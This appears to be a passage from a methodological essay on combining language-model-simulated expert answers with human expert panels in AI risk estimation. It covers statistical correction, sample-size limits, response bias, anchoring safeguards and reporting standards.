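*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) adapts the method for social science. Human answers are the standard, and simulated answers count only as far as they predict the human ones. Adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. By the variance formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. Hullman and colleagues cite another study, which started from 100 human answers to two large social surveys and gained up to 14%.

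Better language models may raise these figures, but people's inconsistency limits how high they can go. If an expert's answers to the same question on two occasions correlate at 0.6, even a perfect simulation of the expert's stable opinion can correlate with a single answer at no more than √0.6, or about 0.77. Even with perfect simulations, 20 such experts could be worth at most 50. Answers about extinction may well be this unstable, since small changes in wording moved the results of the 2023 survey.

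Whether the gain justifies the work depends on what experts cost. SaferAI's panel of nine cost $10,000, or about $1,100 per person. At that price, a simulation that makes 20 experts as informative as 22 saves around $2,200, and one that makes them as informative as 105 saves around $94,000. Broska and colleagues provide a calculation for dividing a budget between people and simulations. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) compares several versions of the correction and offers software that chooses the version and the budget split together. Both papers treat simulated answers as extra measurements, not as a replacement for human data.

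### Few experts, volunteers and unprecedented events

The correction assumes that the interviewed experts are a random sample of the group, or that the organiser knows how likely each was to be included. It also assumes that the language model was not trained on their answers. Panels on AI risk often violate both assumptions, and they are usually small.

A panel of 20 is too small to correct the simulated share of a minority position, such as the view, held by one researcher in twenty, that the risk of extinction is 70% or more. The same method can estimate a share by scoring experts 1 if they hold the view and 0 if they don't, but with 20 experts the standard error is 4.9 points, about as large as the 5% share itself. Reducing it to one point would take about 475 experts. If no simulated expert ever gives such an answer, *c* is zero and the simulation can't reduce the number of experts needed.

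With 20 experts, the organiser can't tell how good the simulation is. A measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true one anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.65, so the panel could be worth anywhere from 20 to 35 people. Hullman and colleagues point out that no method guarantees an unbiased result in a single small sample. They also ask whether researchers still need the simulation once they have enough human answers to measure its bias reliably.

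Relying on volunteers can also bias the correction, because experts who answer a survey may hold different views from those who decline. Suppose half of a profession would answer, with estimates averaging 20%, and the other half would decline, with estimates averaging 5%. The profession's true average is 12.5%. If the simulation gives 10% for everyone, correcting it to match the volunteers adds 10 points and produces 20%. Recruiting more volunteers would narrow the margin of error around 20% without moving the estimate closer to 12.5%.

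Researchers can reduce this bias by giving more weight to answers from groups that rarely respond. Hullman and colleagues describe a method that remains valid if either the weights or the predictions are right. But weights based on employer or country do not help if, among people with the same employer in the same country, the worried ones respond more often. To correct for that, an organiser would have to persuade some non-respondents to answer at least one question.

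Well-known experts can distort the correction too. If the language model repeats the 20 interviewees' published estimates, the differences in step 3 will be close to zero and the measured correlation close to 1. The formula will then give almost full weight to the simulated answers for hundreds of less public experts, even though those answers are guesses. It is safer to draw the panel from experts who have never published an estimate, or to ask a question that none of the interviewees has answered in public.

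When a question is about an event that has never happened, even a perfect correction only reproduces what experts would say, including mistakes like the forecasters' large overestimate in the laboratory trial on biological tasks. An organiser could use resolved forecasts as the standard instead of expert opinion, but questions about catastrophe are not a random sample of the questions that have resolved.

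### Testing questions and filling in parameters

Simulated answers are safer in the early stages of a study, when mistakes do little harm. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, recommend them for early tests of a questionnaire. They tried to predict how members of a Dutch survey panel answered questions from 2023 onwards. GPT-5.4 matched 48% of a respondent's answers to the panel's regular questionnaires when given no information about the person, and 53% when given a profile and the most relevant earlier answers. The predictions were worst for questions that divided people and for people with unusual patterns of answers. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* likewise recommends simulated experts for pilots and for generating hypotheses, but not as a replacement for elicitation.

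A simulated pilot could have exposed the ambiguous question about ransom payments before SaferAI paid anyone to answer it. Simulated pilots are less reliable for testing whether a change of wording affects people's answers. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of 156 experiments in which language models produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. An organiser who tries three versions of an extinction question on simulated researchers may find a difference that real researchers wouldn't show.

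Hullman's blog post *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) suggests using a language model to challenge a study's design instead of predicting its results. The organiser of an AI risk panel could have the model invent several sets of answers, including one with two opposed camps and one with a few very high estimates, then run the planned analysis on each. If the report would look the same for every set, it needs to include more than a median.

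Risk models have many parameters, and human experts rarely have time to estimate them all. Jackson and colleagues recommend checking how much the final result changes when each input varies, since an inaccurate estimate matters less if the result hardly depends on it. Analysts could then use simulated estimates for the less important parameters and have human experts estimate the rest. The ranges used in this check should come from people or data. SaferAI's simulated experts gave ranges that were too narrow for some quantities, which would make those quantities look less important than they are.

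SaferAI asked human experts about one scenario and used simulated experts for the other eight. A design closer to prediction-powered inference would spread the same human effort over randomly chosen parameters from all nine. Analysts could then measure the average ratio of human to simulated estimates, separately for probabilities and quantities, and apply it to the parameters that no human had estimated. They would need experts who know several kinds of attack, and the average ratio would still be wrong for some parameters. But applying it would be better than assuming that the simulated estimates for the other eight scenarios are unbiased.

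Language models can also write the prior distributions that a statistical model later updates with data. Jackson and colleagues describe AutoElicit, a system in which an expert adds knowledge in ordinary language and the language model turns it into numbers. Its developers tested it on structured tasks such as classifying patients, which are much better defined than most questions about AI risk. Another study cited by Jackson and colleagues found that distributions from language models favoured well-documented settings and differed from model to model.

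### What the risk modelling workshop led to

The paper by Jackson and colleagues came out of a workshop where 22 specialists discussed estimates from specialists in a field, expert forecasters and simulated experts. It recommends putting simulated experts through the same kind of structured process as human ones, such as a Delphi study, and combining their estimates with human oversight. It ranks comparing language models above comparing prompts as a research priority, and the cyber results support that order.

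The paper also argues that the evidence a risk model needs depends on how the model is used. A rough estimate may be enough to decide which safeguard to fund first, but deciding whether an AI system has crossed a legal threshold requires cautious, upper-end figures. Simulated experts that leave out the highest estimates are a poor source for decisions about legal thresholds.

Another recommendation is to build several risk models with different assumptions and see where they agree. Workshop participants noted that two risk models can give very different totals and still rank the possible safeguards in the same order. Such agreement is useful evidence only if the models' inputs are reasonably independent. If all the risk models take their numbers from the same language model, the formula for correlated errors applies to them too, and five risk models that agree may provide little more evidence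 than one.

### A blind extra opinion

A simulated panel's estimate can also be used as one more opinion in a human elicitation. The main danger is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. If each expert moved a quarter of the way towards a simulated estimate of 10%, someone at 70% would answer 55% and someone at 0.1% would answer about 2.6%. The standard deviation of the experts' answers would fall from 23 percentage points to about 17, even though nobody had heard a new argument.

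An expert who has already seen a simulated version of their own answer may move towards it, which would make the simulation look more accurate than it is. To prevent this, the organiser can produce the simulated estimate in advance and keep it sealed until every expert has submitted a first estimate and written reasons. The IDEA protocol suits this well because its first round is private. Any correction of the simulation should use the experts' first-round answers.

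After the first round, the facilitator can show panelists the simulated reasons before the number, so that they consider the arguments first. Showing the reasons to a random half of the panel would show how much they change people's answers, and whether the people who change most are the ones with unusual views.

The simulated panel should count as one expert at most. If five simulated experts and nine human experts were weighted equally, the simulated ones would have 36% of the weight in the average, although at an error correlation of 0.9 they provide only about as much information as one independent estimate. The safest choice is to leave them out of the average and publish their estimate beside it.

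### What a study should disclose

Small technical choices can change a simulation's results so much that readers need to know all of them. Cummins (2025) compared 252 defensible ways to produce a silicon sample. These methods varied substantially in how well they ranked respondents, reproduced the distribution of answers and matched the correlations between questionnaires.

A study that uses simulated experts should therefore report:

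- the language models, with version, date and settings, and the full text of the prompts, personas and briefing
- every combination of model and prompt that the researchers tried, and whether they chose among them before or after seeing human answers
- the number of runs and the rule for combining them (*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* proposes ten runs per model)
- each simulated answer from before any feedback, so that readers can count the very high and very low ones
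- how the researchers found the human experts, how many declined, and how well each person's answer matched its simulation
- whether the questions or the human answers were public before the language model's training ended
- the result with and without the simulated answers
- what the human experts saw of the simulation, and when

Publishing a full risk model of a biological attack could help an attacker, so Jackson and colleagues propose giving the most detailed version only to trusted technical bodies. They add that a risk model's structure is often more useful to outsiders than its exact numbers, which tend to be more sensitive. They recommend that independent evaluators check risk models, and that no organisation audit a developer it also sells services to. For a simulated panel, the evaluator should be able to rerun the whole procedure with a language model from another company.
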